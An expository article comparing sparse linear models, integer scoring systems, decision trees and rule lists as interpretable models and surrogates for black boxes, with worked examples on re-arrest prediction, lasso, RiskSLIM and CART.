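# Sparse linear models, decision trees and rule lists as interpretable baselines: how they compare as explanations

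## The same prediction written as a weighted sum, a tree and an ordered list

Sparse linear models, decision trees and rule lists are predictive models that a person can read in full. All three learn from a table of past cases. Each row describes one case, such as a patient, a loan applicant or a defendant. The last column records the outcome, and each of the others holds one feature. In binary classification the outcome is yes or no, and the model has to predict it for new cases. A learning algorithm chooses the model using one part of the table, the training data. Researchers then count the model's correct predictions on held-out data, rows that the algorithm never saw, because a model can do well on its training rows by memorising chance details in them.

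A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and predicts yes when the total reaches a cut-off. It is sparse when most of its weights are zero, so only a few features affect the prediction. In a decision tree, the answer to each question about the case determines the next question, until the case reaches a leaf, an end point with a prediction. A rule list, also called a decision list, is an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies gives the prediction. The "if" part of a rule is its antecedent. The last rule, called the default rule, applies to every case that no earlier rule covers.

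Researchers often use these models as baselines for black boxes, which *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines as models whose workings people cannot follow, either because they are too complex or because their owners keep them secret. An interpretable baseline can be a rival, which learns from the same outcomes as the black box and could replace it if it were as accurate. It can also be a surrogate, which learns to imitate the black box's predictions so that people can read the simple model as a description of the complex one. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (Aïvodji, Ferry and colleagues, 2019) calls the first approach transparent-box design and the second black-box explanation.

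Errors make a rival model less accurate, but they make a surrogate a false account of the model it approximates. Rudin and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica built an approximation to COMPAS in which race was an important variable, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin and colleagues reject that inference because a variable can matter in an approximation without mattering in the original.

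### One rule in three forms

The ProPublica data also supply a convenient example of an interpretable rival. They cover people in Broward County, Florida, who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 or 2014, and the outcome is whether the person faced a new criminal charge within two years ("re-arrest" for short). Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, obtained the following list from two features, age and the number of prior offences:

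```
if priors are over 3, predict yes
else if age is under 25 and priors are 2 or 3, predict yes
else predict no
```

The same rule as a tree, with one condition per question, has four leaves:

```
priors over 3?
    yes: predict YES
    no:  age under 25?
             no:  predict NO
             yes: priors 2 or 3?
                      yes: predict YES
                      no:  predict NO
```

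And as a weighted sum, where a square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise:

$$2\,[\text{priors} > 3] + [\text{age} < 25] + [\text{priors } 2\text{ or }3] \;\ge\; 2 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{yes}.$$

The rule separates people into only six groups (two age ranges times three bands of priors), so you can easily check that the three versions always agree. For example, among people with two priors, a 22-year-old scores 1 + 1 = 2 and gets a yes, while a 40-year-old scores 1 and gets a no.

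The three models make the same predictions but explain them differently. A 22-year-old with five priors matches the first rule in the list, so age is never considered. The weighted sum gives the same person two points for priors and one for age, but does not indicate that the age point is unnecessary for the prediction. However, the total of 3 shows that the person is one point above the cut-off, which neither the list nor the tree records.

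### Where the forms part

The re-arrest rule is small in every form. Other rules are small in one form and large, or impossible, in another.

Suppose the right prediction is yes when "(A and B) or (C and D)" is true, for four yes/no features. A list needs two rules and a default: if A and B, yes; else if C and D, yes; else no. A tree tests A and B separately, so "A and B" can fail in two places, once when A is absent and once when A is present but B is not. The tree needs a copy of the C–D tests in each place. *Decision Graphs* shows this tree, which has seven leaves. Pagallo's *Learning DNF by Decision Trees* calls this the replication problem. The problem grows quickly. With nine features and three antecedents of three conditions each, a tree built the same way has forty leaves, while the list has three rules and a default.

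Replication also makes learning harder, which is arguably the more serious problem. The algorithm must learn each copy of the repeated questions from only a fraction of the relevant training cases. Pagallo notes that it then needs many more examples to avoid branching wrongly or stopping too early.

No weighted sum can express this rule at all, whatever its weights. Call the weights $w_A, w_B, w_C, w_D$ and the cut-off $t$. The cases that have only A and B, or only C and D, must come out as yes:

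$$w_A + w_B \ge t, \qquad w_C + w_D \ge t, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w_A+w_B+w_C+w_D \ge 2t.$$

The cases that have only A and C, or only B and D, must come out as no:

$$w_A + w_C < t, \qquad w_B + w_D < t, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w_A+w_B+w_C+w_D < 2t.$$

They cannot both hold. This is an instance of a general test for functions of yes/no features, which Lozin, Razgon and colleagues (2018) state in *Linear read-once and related Boolean functions*. A weighted sum can represent such a function exactly when no collection of yes-cases has the same total for every feature as an equally large collection of no-cases.

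Ordinary decisions can follow rules of this shape. *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (2026) gives the example of a school that passes students who succeed in at least one literary and one science subject. If the subjects are French, English, mathematics and physics, a student fails by failing both French and English, or both mathematics and physics, which is "(A and B) or (C and D)" again. No points system reproduces this rule. If the school instead requires any three of the four subjects, a points system works, with one point per subject and a cut-off of 3.

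That kind of counting rule is where weighted sums come out ahead. "At least three of five" is a single line:

$$[A]+[B]+[C]+[D]+[E] \ge 3.$$

If every rule before the default predicts yes, the list needs ten rules, one for each way of choosing three features from five. Letting some rules predict no can shorten the list to seven rules and a default. The first four rules handle the cases where A and B are both present or both absent, and the other three predict yes for any two of C, D and E. The tree needs twenty leaves, because the path to each yes-leaf gives a yes rule and the path to each no-leaf gives a no rule, and it takes ten rules to cover the yes-cases and another ten to cover the no-cases. Rossman (2020), in *Shrinkage of Decision Lists and DNF Formulas*, gives the general inequality that the smallest tree has at least as many leaves as the smallest set of yes rules and the smallest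 set of no rules combined. By the same count, a majority vote among eleven features takes 462 yes rules or a tree of 924 leaves. Pagallo used that function as a test case, and both a standard tree learner and her own improved algorithm did badly on it.

| Rule | List | Tree, one condition per question | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-arrest example | 2 rules and a default | 4 leaves | 3 weights and a cut-off |
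| (A and B) or (C and D) | 2 rules and a default | 7 leaves | none exists |
| At least three of five | 10 yes rules and a default | 20 leaves | 5 equal weights and a cut-off |

These counts depend on which features the table contains. With added columns for "A and B" and "C and D", the weighted sum that was impossible before can give one point for each and use a cut-off of 1. The tree for "(A and B) or (C and D and E)" has eight questions if each tests a single feature, but only two if Pagallo's compound features are available. However, a person or an algorithm has to pick the right combinations from many candidates, and readers have to understand each compound column.

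### Translating between lists and trees

Rivest (1987) introduced lists as a formal object in *Learning Decision Lists* and observed that the "true" branch of each rule always leads to an answer, never to another question. A list is therefore a one-sided tree, provided that a node can test a whole antecedent at once. Conversely, a tree becomes a list when each path from the top to a leaf is written as one rule, so the four-leaf re-arrest tree becomes a list of four rules. Their order does not matter because every person follows exactly one path. Rossman notes that the list has as many rules as the tree has leaves.

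So rewriting a tree as a list never makes it longer, but rewriting a list as a tree of single-condition questions can make it much longer, as it did when three lines became seven leaves.

Rivest's theorem measures the size of a tree by the most questions on any path, and the size of a rule list by the most conditions in any rule. Rivest proved that for any size $k$ smaller than the number of features, lists can express everything trees can, and some things trees cannot. For example, a list with two conditions per rule can express "(A and B) or (C and D)", but a tree of depth two cannot. A tree of depth $k$ can depend on at most $2^k-1$ features, as *Interpretable DNFs* (2025) notes. That is three features at depth two, and the formula depends on four.

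Kohavi and Benson (1993), in *Research Note on Decision Lists*, repaired a mistaken step about unordered sets of rules in Rivest's argument by proving a stronger result. Their function predicts the value of feature 1 unless all the other features are present, in which case it predicts the opposite. A list with two conditions per rule can express this function for any number of features, but a tree must have at least one path that tests every feature.

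The theorem limits the number of conditions in each rule but not the number of rules, so it does not support Aïvodji and colleagues' conclusion that lists allow more compact models and hence "higher interpretability". With five features, the obvious list for Kohavi and Benson's function has ten lines, and the obvious tree has ten leaves. The list keeps each line short by relying on order, so a reader who wants to know what the last line covers has to rule out the nine before it. In *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation*, Dash, Günlük and Wei (2018) make this point about lists in general and add that the usual size measures for rule sets, lists and trees are not directly comparable.

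A rule list can also be written as a weighted sum whenever each antecedent has a single condition, as Lozin and colleagues note. For example, the list "if A, yes; else if B, no; else if C, yes; else no" gives the same predictions as the sum $4[A] - 2[B] + [C]$ with a cut-off of 1, because each weight is large enough to override all the later ones. According to *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms*, the integer weights grow exponentially with the length $k$ of the list, reaching a magnitude of $2^{\Theta(k)}$. The re-arrest rule has a simple weighted sum because its tree is already a list of this kind, in which every question has a branch that leads directly to an answer.

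### Four qualities of an explanation

A model's usefulness as an explanation depends partly on how compactly it can express a rule, and four other qualities also affect how the forms compare.

One way to compare the three forms is by whether they give a short, sufficient reason for each prediction. A set of feature values is sufficient if it fixes the prediction whatever the other features are. In the running example, "priors over 3" is sufficient for a yes, so the reason can leave out the person's age. A minimal sufficient reason is a smallest such set for a given case, and it can be shorter than the path or rule the case followed.

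Simulatability is how well a person can work out a model's output from the model and the input. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes the total size of a model from the work that one prediction takes. The tree for "at least three of five" has twenty leaves, but each case needs only three to five questions. The ten-rule list is shorter, but a case gets a no only after failing all ten rules. Lipton concludes that none of these forms is interpretable in itself, since a long enough list or a deep enough tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

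Stability is how little a model and its explanations change after small changes to the data or the features. Angelino and colleagues fitted the running example ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the data each time, and always got the same list. Linear weights can be less stable than they look. Lipton points out that the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the table also has columns for old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

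Fidelity, which applies only to surrogates, is how often or how closely a surrogate's predictions match those of the black box. Accuracy compares predictions with what actually happened, so a surrogate can have high fidelity to a black box that is usually wrong. If a surrogate matches the black box on 95 cases in 100, then in the other five it explains a prediction that the black box did not make.

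## Sparse linear models and integer scores

The weighted sum for re-arrest gives only a yes or a no. Logistic regression, the standard linear model for yes/no outcomes, turns the sum into a probability. With weights $w_j$ for the features $x_j$, it adds a constant $w_0$ to the sum and converts the total $s$ into the predicted probability of a yes:

$$s = w_0 + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_px_p, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

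A total of 0 gives 50%, a total of 2 gives 88% and a total of −2 gives 12%.

The learning algorithm chooses the weights that minimise the log loss on the training data. Each case adds the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. That is 0.11 if the probability was 90% and 2.30 if it was 10%, so confident mistakes increase the loss most.

Minimising the log loss alone gives almost every feature a non-zero weight. The lasso makes the model sparse through regularisation, a penalty added to the training error. Here the penalty is the sum of the absolute weights times a constant $\lambda$. With $y_i = 1$ for a yes and $-1$ for a no, the objective for $n$ training cases is

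$$\min_{w_0,\,w}\;\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i s_i}\right) \;+\; \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{p}|w_j|.$$

Researchers usually try many values of $\lambda$ and compare the resulting models on held-out data. Larger values leave fewer features in the model.

### Why the lasso sets weights to exactly zero

Take a single weight $w$ and hold the others fixed. Let $z$ be the value that would fit best without a penalty. Near $z$ the loss is roughly a parabola, so, with suitable scaling, the algorithm has to minimise

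$$\tfrac12 (w-z)^2 + \lambda|w|.$$

For positive $w$, the slope of this expression is $w - z + \lambda$, which reaches zero at $w = z - \lambda$. That solution exists only if $z$ is larger than $\lambda$. By symmetry, the solution for negative $w$ is $w = z + \lambda$, which exists only if $z$ is less than $-\lambda$. If $z$ lies between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, the minimum is at zero. This rule, known as soft-thresholding, moves $z$ towards zero by $\lambda$ and stops at zero.

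With $\lambda = 0.5$, the unpenalised weights 2.0, 0.7, 0.4 and −0.3 become 1.5, 0.2, 0 and 0. The third weight is 0 because moving it to 0.1 would improve the fit by 0.035 but add 0.05 to the penalty.

Ridge regression instead penalizes squared weights. With a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2$, the same move would add only 0.0025, so it would lower the total objective. The four weights become 1.33, 0.47, 0.27 and −0.20, all smaller than before but none zero.

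With many features, the algorithm cycles through the weights and applies the rule to each until the weights stop changing. If a feature ends with zero weight, the average of its value times the model's prediction error is no larger than $\lambda$, so the feature is too weakly related to the remaining errors to justify the penalty on a nonzero weight.

### Reading one prediction

Suppose that a model for re-arrest has a constant of −1.0 and three yes/no features. "Priors over 3" has a weight of 1.1, "age under 25" has 0.7 and "has a job" has −0.9. A 22-year-old with five priors and a job gets

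$$s = -1.0 + 1.1 + 0.7 - 0.9 = -0.1, \qquad p = 47.5\%.$$

The total $s$ is the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the probability of a yes divided by the probability of a no. Adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds, so each weight converts into an odds ratio. Having more than three priors multiplies the odds by $e^{1.1} = 3.0$, being under 25 multiplies them by 2.0, and having a job multiplies them by 0.41.

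The job cancels most of the effect of the priors. Without the job, the total would be 0.8 and the probability 69%. The re-arrest list doesn't allow this kind of offsetting, because its first rule already determines the prediction.

The odds ratio is the same for everyone, but the change in probability depends on a person's starting risk. Having more than three priors would raise a person from 27% to 52%, but someone already at 90% only to 96%. A reader who takes "three times the odds" to mean "three times the risk" will greatly overestimate the effect for people at high risk.

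### How weights mislead

The arithmetic behind a prediction is exact, but people usually also read the weights as a ranking of which features matter, and that reading can be wrong for several reasons.

The size of a weight depends on the feature's units. A weight of 0.05 per year of age is the same as 0.5 per decade. The predictions are identical, but age looks ten times as important in the second version. The lasso penalty on age is also ten times as large, so changing the units can push age out of the model. The usual fix is to standardise, which means dividing each feature by its standard deviation before fitting. The units then no longer affect the penalty, but each weight now also reflects how much its feature varies. A yes/no feature that holds for 1% of people has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so a weight of 2 becomes 0.2. The standardised weight is small because few people have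 the feature, even though having it multiplies the odds by 7.4.

The lasso shrinks every weight it keeps towards zero. In the example above, weights of 2.0 and 0.7 became 1.5 and 0.2, so their ratio rose from about three to more than seven. The odds ratio for the stronger feature fell from 7.4 to 4.5. Refitting the model on the selected features without the penalty removes this distortion, but it does not bring back the features that the penalty removed, which may have been useful.

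**Correlated features.** If a table contains the same column twice, the weights (1.5, 0), (0.75, 0.75) and (0, 1.5) give identical predictions and identical lasso penalties, so the objective doesn't favour any of them. A zero weight may therefore only mean that the model used a near-duplicate instead, and a small change in the data can switch which near-duplicate it uses. Grouping the columns helps because their combined weight of 1.5 is well determined, even though its division between them is arbitrary.

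Correlation can also reverse a sign, as in Lipton's example of vaccination and flu. Suppose that 200 patients fall into four groups by the severity of their illness and whether they take a drug, and the outcome is admission to hospital:

| | On the drug | Not on the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severe illness | 72 of 90 admitted (80%) | 9 of 10 admitted (90%) |
| Mild illness | 1 of 10 admitted (10%) | 18 of 90 admitted (20%) |
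| Everyone | 73 of 100 admitted | 27 of 100 admitted |

A logistic model with the drug as its only feature gives it a weight of +1.99, so the odds of admission are 7.3 times as high for patients on the drug. Adding severity to the model changes the drug's weight to −0.81, an odds ratio of 0.44. Both models fit their columns perfectly. The first weight compares everyone on the drug with everyone off it, while the second compares patients of equal severity. Standardising or refitting cannot settle which comparison a reader wants, and if the table has no column for severity, only the first is available.

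**Suppressor variables.** A suppressor has no relation to the outcome on its own, but it improves predictions by helping the model correct another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that affects blood pressure but is equally common at all ages. Blood pressure also rises with age, so the model may have to adjust for age.

Suppose healthy young people have a blood pressure of 110 and ill young people 120, while healthy old people have 130 and ill old people 140. If the four groups are the same size, no cut-off on blood pressure alone classifies more than three quarters of people correctly. A rule that subtracts 20 from the blood pressure of old people and predicts illness at 115 or above classifies everyone correctly. The rule gives old age a large negative weight, so a reader could conclude that old age protects against the disease, although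 half of the old and half of the young are ill.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) illustrates the problem with two measurements, $x_1 = s + d$ and $x_2 = d$, where $s$ is the signal and $d$ is noise. The model recovers the signal as $x_1 - x_2$. Its weights are 1 and −1, which suggests that the two measurements are equally important, although $x_2$ contains only noise.

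The suppressor's weight can be the larger of the two. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives a more general version in which the second measurement is the noise times a constant $d_2$, and its weight is inversely proportional to $d_2$. If the second measurement contains the noise at a tenth of the strength, its weight becomes −10. Standardising cancels the factor of ten but still leaves a non-zero weight.

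*Scrutinizing XAI* goes too far in concluding that such cases refute the common view that linear models are easy to interpret. A reader of the blood-pressure model can see exactly how it computes each prediction, and can work out how the prediction would change if a person's blood pressure fell. But the reader cannot infer from a weight that the feature is related to the outcome.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) describes a correction by Haufe and colleagues that replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the blood-pressure example, the covariance for old age is zero. The covariances show how each feature is associated with the output, but they no longer show how the model calculates it. They don't add up to the prediction, and a feature the model ignores gets a non-zero value if it correlates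 with the output.

### Penalising the number of weights

The lasso penalises the size of the weights as a stand-in for the number of non-zero weights. A more direct method adds a fixed penalty $C$ for each non-zero weight, whatever its size. In the one-weight problem, with $C = 0.125$, the unpenalised weights 2.0, 0.7, 0.4 and −0.3 become 2.0, 0.7, 0 and 0. The lasso selects the same two weights but also shrinks them.

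A model with a penalty or cap on the number of features is harder to fit than the lasso. The lasso objective is convex, so an algorithm can find the minimum by moving downhill. With a penalty or cap on the count, the algorithm has to choose among subsets of features, and there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose ten features from a thousand. This problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large instance quickly.

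Exact solvers use branch and bound. They split the set of possible models in two by whether a model uses a given feature, then split each half again. For each branch they compute a lower bound, a value of the training objective that no model in the branch can beat. They discard the branch if its bound is worse than the best model found so far. When no branches remain, the solver has proved that no model in the stated class has a lower training objective. This proof is called a certificate of optimality. If time runs out first, the difference between the best model's objective and the lowest remaining bound, called the optimality gap, is the most that the objective could still improve.

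*Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) describes exact methods for sparse logistic regression as less mature than those for ordinary least squares. The logistic regression methods have since improved. Liu, Lodi and Shafiee (2026) compute lower bounds faster in *GPU-friendly and Linearly Convergent First-order Methods for Certifying Optimal k-sparse GLMs*. They let each decision to include or exclude a feature take fractional values, which gives an easier problem whose minimum never exceeds the true one. They solve this problem mostly with matrix multiplications, which run well on graphics processors.

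On artificial data with 16,000 cases, 16,000 features and a cap of ten non-zero weights, their method certified the best logistic model in under five minutes. The commercial solver Gurobi had an optimality gap of 35% after two hours, and MOSEK, another commercial solver, ran out of memory. On a drug-discovery dataset with 2,300 cases and almost 90,000 features, their method certified a 25-feature model in about ten minutes, while Gurobi did not finish in two hours.

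The certificate covers an objective that also includes a small squared penalty and a limit on the size of each weight. It applies only to the training data, so a certified model can still predict worse on new cases than an uncertified one. Liu and colleagues argue that exact methods matter most when features are numerous or highly correlated, because the lasso can then give poor solutions.

### Scores that people can add by hand

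Even a linear model with only five weights is hard to add up by hand if the weights are numbers like 53.2, 41.1 and −61.8. Scoring systems restrict the weights to small whole numbers, called points, so that a person can add them without a calculator. Doctors have long used hand-made scoring systems, such as the CHADS2 score for stroke risk. Several newer methods learn the points from data.

Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, introduced SLIM, which minimises the number of wrong predictions plus a penalty on the number of non-zero weights, using whole-number weights only. They worked with the sleep laboratory of Massachusetts General Hospital on screening for sleep apnoea. Rudin and colleagues reproduce a score from this line of work:

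| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Age 60 or over | 4 |
| Hypertension | 4 |
| Body mass index 30 or over | 2 |
| Body mass index 40 or over | 2 |
| Female | −6 |

A patient screens positive with a total above 1, so any one of the first three features is enough for a man. A woman loses 6 points and needs at least 8 from the other features, so she must be over 60 with hypertension, or have one of those two and a body mass index of at least 40. The table is short, but working out what it implies for women takes some thought.

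SLIM gives a yes or no at one cut-off. Ustun and Rudin (2016) next developed RiskSLIM in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*. RiskSLIM minimises the log loss, so each total corresponds to a probability. Points typically range from −5 to 5, and a penalty or cap limits the number of features with nonzero points. The best-known RiskSLIM score is 2HELPS2B, which intensive care units use to predict seizures from brain recordings. Its six features carry 1 or 2 points each. A total of 3 means a 50% risk, 4 means 73% and 5 means 88%. Each point adds one unit of log-odds, so it multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

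Fitting a lasso model and rounding its weights is an obvious shortcut to integer scores, but it can drop features or distort the predicted probabilities. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) illustrates both problems with the lasso weights 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15. Rounding them gives 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, which drops half of the features. Multiplying them by 3.45 first, so that the largest becomes 5, and then rounding gives 5, 3, 3, 2, 1, 1. This keeps all six features in roughly the right proportions, but makes every total about 3.45 times too large. A person whose true log-odds are 1, a probability of 73%, then gets a prediction of 97%.

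Ustun and Rudin compared RiskSLIM with these shortcuts on six public datasets, allowing at most five features. The table gives the AUC and calibration error on held-out data. AUC is the probability that a random yes-case has a higher score than a random no-case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted risk and the actual share of yes-cases.

| Outcome to predict | Rounding | Rescaling, then rounding | All weights set to ±1 | RiskSLIM |
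|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 0.787, 10.5% | 0.813, 19.5% | 0.814, 25.4% | 0.854, 2.6% |
| Breast cancer | 0.832, 10.5% | 0.846, 16.2% | 0.842, 8.5% | 0.843, 5.0% |
| Poisonous mushroom | 0.890, 22.1% | 0.951, 8.0% | 0.969, 19.9% | 0.989, 1.8% |
| Re-arrest after prison | 0.555, 7.3% | 0.692, 24.2% | 0.698, 21.8% | 0.699, 2.4% |
| Spam e-mail | 0.620, 15.0% | 0.875, 29.5% | 0.861, 33.4% | 0.928, 11.7% |
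| Opening a bank account | 0.574, 2.6% | 0.700, 11.2% | 0.715, 6.2% | 0.760, 1.3% |

RiskSLIM performs much better than plain rounding, but its advantage over the other shortcuts is more mixed. For re-arrest, setting every weight to 1 or −1 ranks people almost exactly as well as RiskSLIM does, but the predicted risks are off by 22 percentage points on average, against 2.4 for RiskSLIM. The cruder score is therefore reasonable for ranking cases, but not for estimating a person's probability of re-arrest.

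Better rounding also narrows the difference. Ustun and Rudin rounded the coefficients of 1,100 penalised models to whole numbers, adjusted the points to reduce the log loss and kept the best result. This matched RiskSLIM's AUC on the income and bank data. Within its 20-minute limit, RiskSLIM proved its score optimal on only two of the six datasets, and on the spam data the optimality gap was still 28%.

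FasterRisk is faster but does not provide the certificate. It builds a model one feature at a time, keeping the ten best partial models at each step, and then swaps single features to collect other models that fit almost as well. For each of these it tries about twenty multipliers and rounds the weights one by one, each time choosing the rounding that increases the loss least. The total score is divided by the multiplier before it is converted to a probability. In the lasso example, people would add up the points 5, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, and the risk table would divide the total by 3.45. This preserves the finer proportions between the weights without inflating the predictions.

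On six datasets, FasterRisk had higher AUC than RiskSLIM. The margin was widest on COMPAS and a set of loan data, where many features are highly correlated. RiskSLIM failed to finish within 15 minutes for scores with more than two features on COMPAS and more than one on the loan data. On the mushroom data, where RiskSLIM certified its answer, FasterRisk's example score has the same five features with the same points.

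More recent methods mostly change the objective. Shiina, Ikeda and Takano (2026), in *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization*, optimise a close lower bound on AUC and limit the number of questions instead of the number of non-zero weights. Counting questions reflects the user's work more accurately, because if age appears as four bands, one question covers all four. Their scores took at most a few minutes to compute and often had higher AUC than those from regularised and stepwise regression, though these are weaker baselines than RiskSLIM.

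*Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) optimises net benefit, which is the benefit of correct alarms minus the harm of false ones, at the risk thresholds people use to make decisions. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Molero-Río and D'Ambrosio that selects feature cut-offs such as "age 60 or over" together with the points, so the cut-offs need not be fixed in advance.

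*Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (Georgantas and Richiardi, 2026) builds up points by making many small corrections to earlier errors. On classification tasks, its scores needed 60% fewer rules on average than those from AutoScore, a popular tool that ranks features and then assigns points. AutoScore is a fairly weak benchmark, though. Liu, Zhong and colleagues left it out of their main charts because some of its results were poor enough to distort the scale.

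*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) points out that whole numbers alone do not make a score usable at the bedside. In the seizure project, for example, the neurologists wanted a second version with at most four features, no redundant categories, few thresholds to check, and signs that agreed with medical knowledge. A history of seizures, for instance, could not lower the predicted risk.

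Within 20 minutes, RiskSLIM found the provably best score that met all the doctors' requirements, with an AUC of 0.801. The best rounded score that met them had an AUC of 0.754. A penalised logistic model with unrounded weights, which was limited to four features but didn't have to meet some of the other requirements, reached only 0.742. Someone who had tried only these alternatives would probably have blamed the requirements for the low AUC. Because RiskSLIM's score was provably the best, the effect of the requirements could be measured by comparing it with a logistic model with 29 features and none of the restrictions, which reached 0.844.

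Constraining the signs of the weights also makes a score easier to accept, without making its points easier to interpret. In the blood-pressure example, requiring that old age never lower the predicted risk would remove the misleading negative weight and the correction it provided, making the predictions less accurate.

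## Decision trees, grown greedily or optimised

Unlike a scoring system, which applies the same features to every person, a decision tree uses only the features on the path that a person follows. Learning a tree therefore means choosing which questions to ask and where to put them. The standard algorithm is CART (classification and regression trees), which Leo Breiman and three colleagues published in 1984. CART is greedy, meaning that it picks the question that looks best for the top of the tree, called the root, splits the cases by the answer, and repeats the process on each part without revisiting earlier choices.

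### How CART grows a tree

CART needs a measure of how mixed a group of cases is. Gini impurity is the probability that two random draws from the group have different outcomes. If a share $p$ of the group are yes-cases, it equals

$$G = 1 - p^2 - (1-p)^2 = 2p(1-p).$$

The impurity is 0 when all outcomes in a group agree and 0.5 when the group is evenly split. To score a question, CART multiplies the impurity of each resulting group by its number of cases and adds the two products. A group with $a$ yes-cases and $b$ no-cases contributes $2ab/(a+b)$. CART picks the question with the lowest total.

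Take twelve invented people:

| Age | 20 | 23 | 46 | 22 | 30 | 24 | 35 | 41 | 21 | 29 | 38 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priors | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Re-arrested | no | no | no | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

With six yes-cases and six no-cases, the total before any split is 6. CART tries a cut-off between each pair of neighbouring values, which gives seven questions about priors and eleven about age. Here are the best question about age and several about priors:

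| Question | If true | If false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priors over 1 | 6 yes, 3 no | 0 yes, 3 no | 4.00 |
| Priors over 2 | 5 yes, 2 no | 1 yes, 4 no | 4.46 |
| Priors over 3 | 4 yes, 0 no | 2 yes, 6 no | 3.00 |
| Priors over 4 | 3 yes, 0 no | 3 yes, 6 no | 4.00 |
| Age under 30 | 4 yes, 2 no | 2 yes, 4 no | 5.33 |

CART chooses the split "priors over 3". The four people above the cut-off all have the same outcome, so they form a leaf. CART then repeats the search on the other eight. The best split for them is "age under 25", which lowers their total from 3 to 2. Among the four younger people, "priors over 1" separates the outcomes perfectly. The result is the four-leaf re-arrest tree from the first section.

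The age question shows why CART uses impurity instead of counting errors. Predicting no for all eight people gets two wrong. The best predictions after the age question still get two wrong, and no other single question does better, so an algorithm that counted errors would find no improvement and stop. Gini impurity falls because the question separates out four people who are all no-cases, which makes the next question useful. Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024) compared methods on 109 datasets in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* and found that greedy trees were significantly more accurate with Gini impurity or entropy, a similar measure, than with error counts.

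If CART keeps splitting until every leaf is pure, it will fit chance details. The usual remedy is to grow a large tree and then prune it from the bottom. Cost-complexity pruning picks the subtree $T$ of the grown tree that minimises

$$\frac{\text{errors}(T)}{n} + \lambda \cdot \text{leaves}(T),$$

where $n$ is the number of training cases and $\lambda$ is the price of a leaf. In the example, the full tree costs $4\lambda$, the root question alone costs $\tfrac{2}{12} + 2\lambda$ and a single leaf costs $\tfrac{6}{12} + \lambda$. Pruning therefore keeps four leaves if $\lambda$ is below 1/12, two leaves if it is between 1/12 and 1/3, and one leaf above that. It never keeps three, because the age question corrects no errors by itself. Users normally choose $\lambda$ on held-out data, as they do for the lasso.

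### Where greedy learning fails

Suppose that the outcome is yes when exactly one of two features, A and B, is present. This pattern is known as exclusive-or. A third feature, C, is irrelevant, but in a sample of 40 cases it happens to be slightly more common among the yes-cases:

| | C present | C absent |
|---|---|---|
| Only A (yes) | 6 | 4 |
| Only B (yes) | 6 | 4 |
| Both (no) | 4 | 6 |
| Neither (no) | 4 | 6 |

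The total impurity is 20. A question about A or B leaves ten yes-cases and ten no-cases on each side, so the total stays at 20. A question about C lowers it to 19.2, so CART puts C at the root. Both halves then contain the original exclusive-or problem, and again neither A nor B helps by itself. If CART is set to stop when no question helps, it stops here, with 16 errors in 40 cases. If it continues, it builds the same A–B subtree twice and ends with eight leaves, although a tree with A at the root needs only four. Pruning cannot fix this because it removes questions from the bottom of the tree, and the unnecessary question is at the top.

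The eight-leaf tree predicts every case correctly, but it is a worse explanation. Every path includes a condition on C that makes no difference. Readers who don't compare the two copies of the A–B subtree may also conclude that A and B work differently when C is present.

Software can sometimes simplify a greedily grown tree after training. *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence* (2026) describes a search for the smallest tree that makes identical predictions. It turns each leaf into a row of a small table, leaves features that are not on the leaf's path unspecified, and looks for the smallest tree that reproduces each leaf's prediction whatever values the unspecified features take. The problem is NP-hard, but solvers can handle small trees. The result is a shorter explanation that keeps any wrong predictions the greedy tree made.

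Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, prove that for any depth limit there are datasets on which a greedy tree does barely better than chance, while a tree from their partly exhaustive search is almost perfect. Real data are rarely so unfavourable to greedy trees, and the measured differences are much smaller.

### What a path says and leaves out

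Rudin and colleagues describe a hospital's treatment tree as a set of questions to ask the patient, with a treatment at each leaf. A clinician asks only the questions on that patient's path.

The leaves of a decision tree do not overlap, and the path to each leaf completely describes the group in it. An auditor can count the people in one leaf and check their outcomes without looking at the rest of the tree, whereas a line in a rule list depends on the lines before it.

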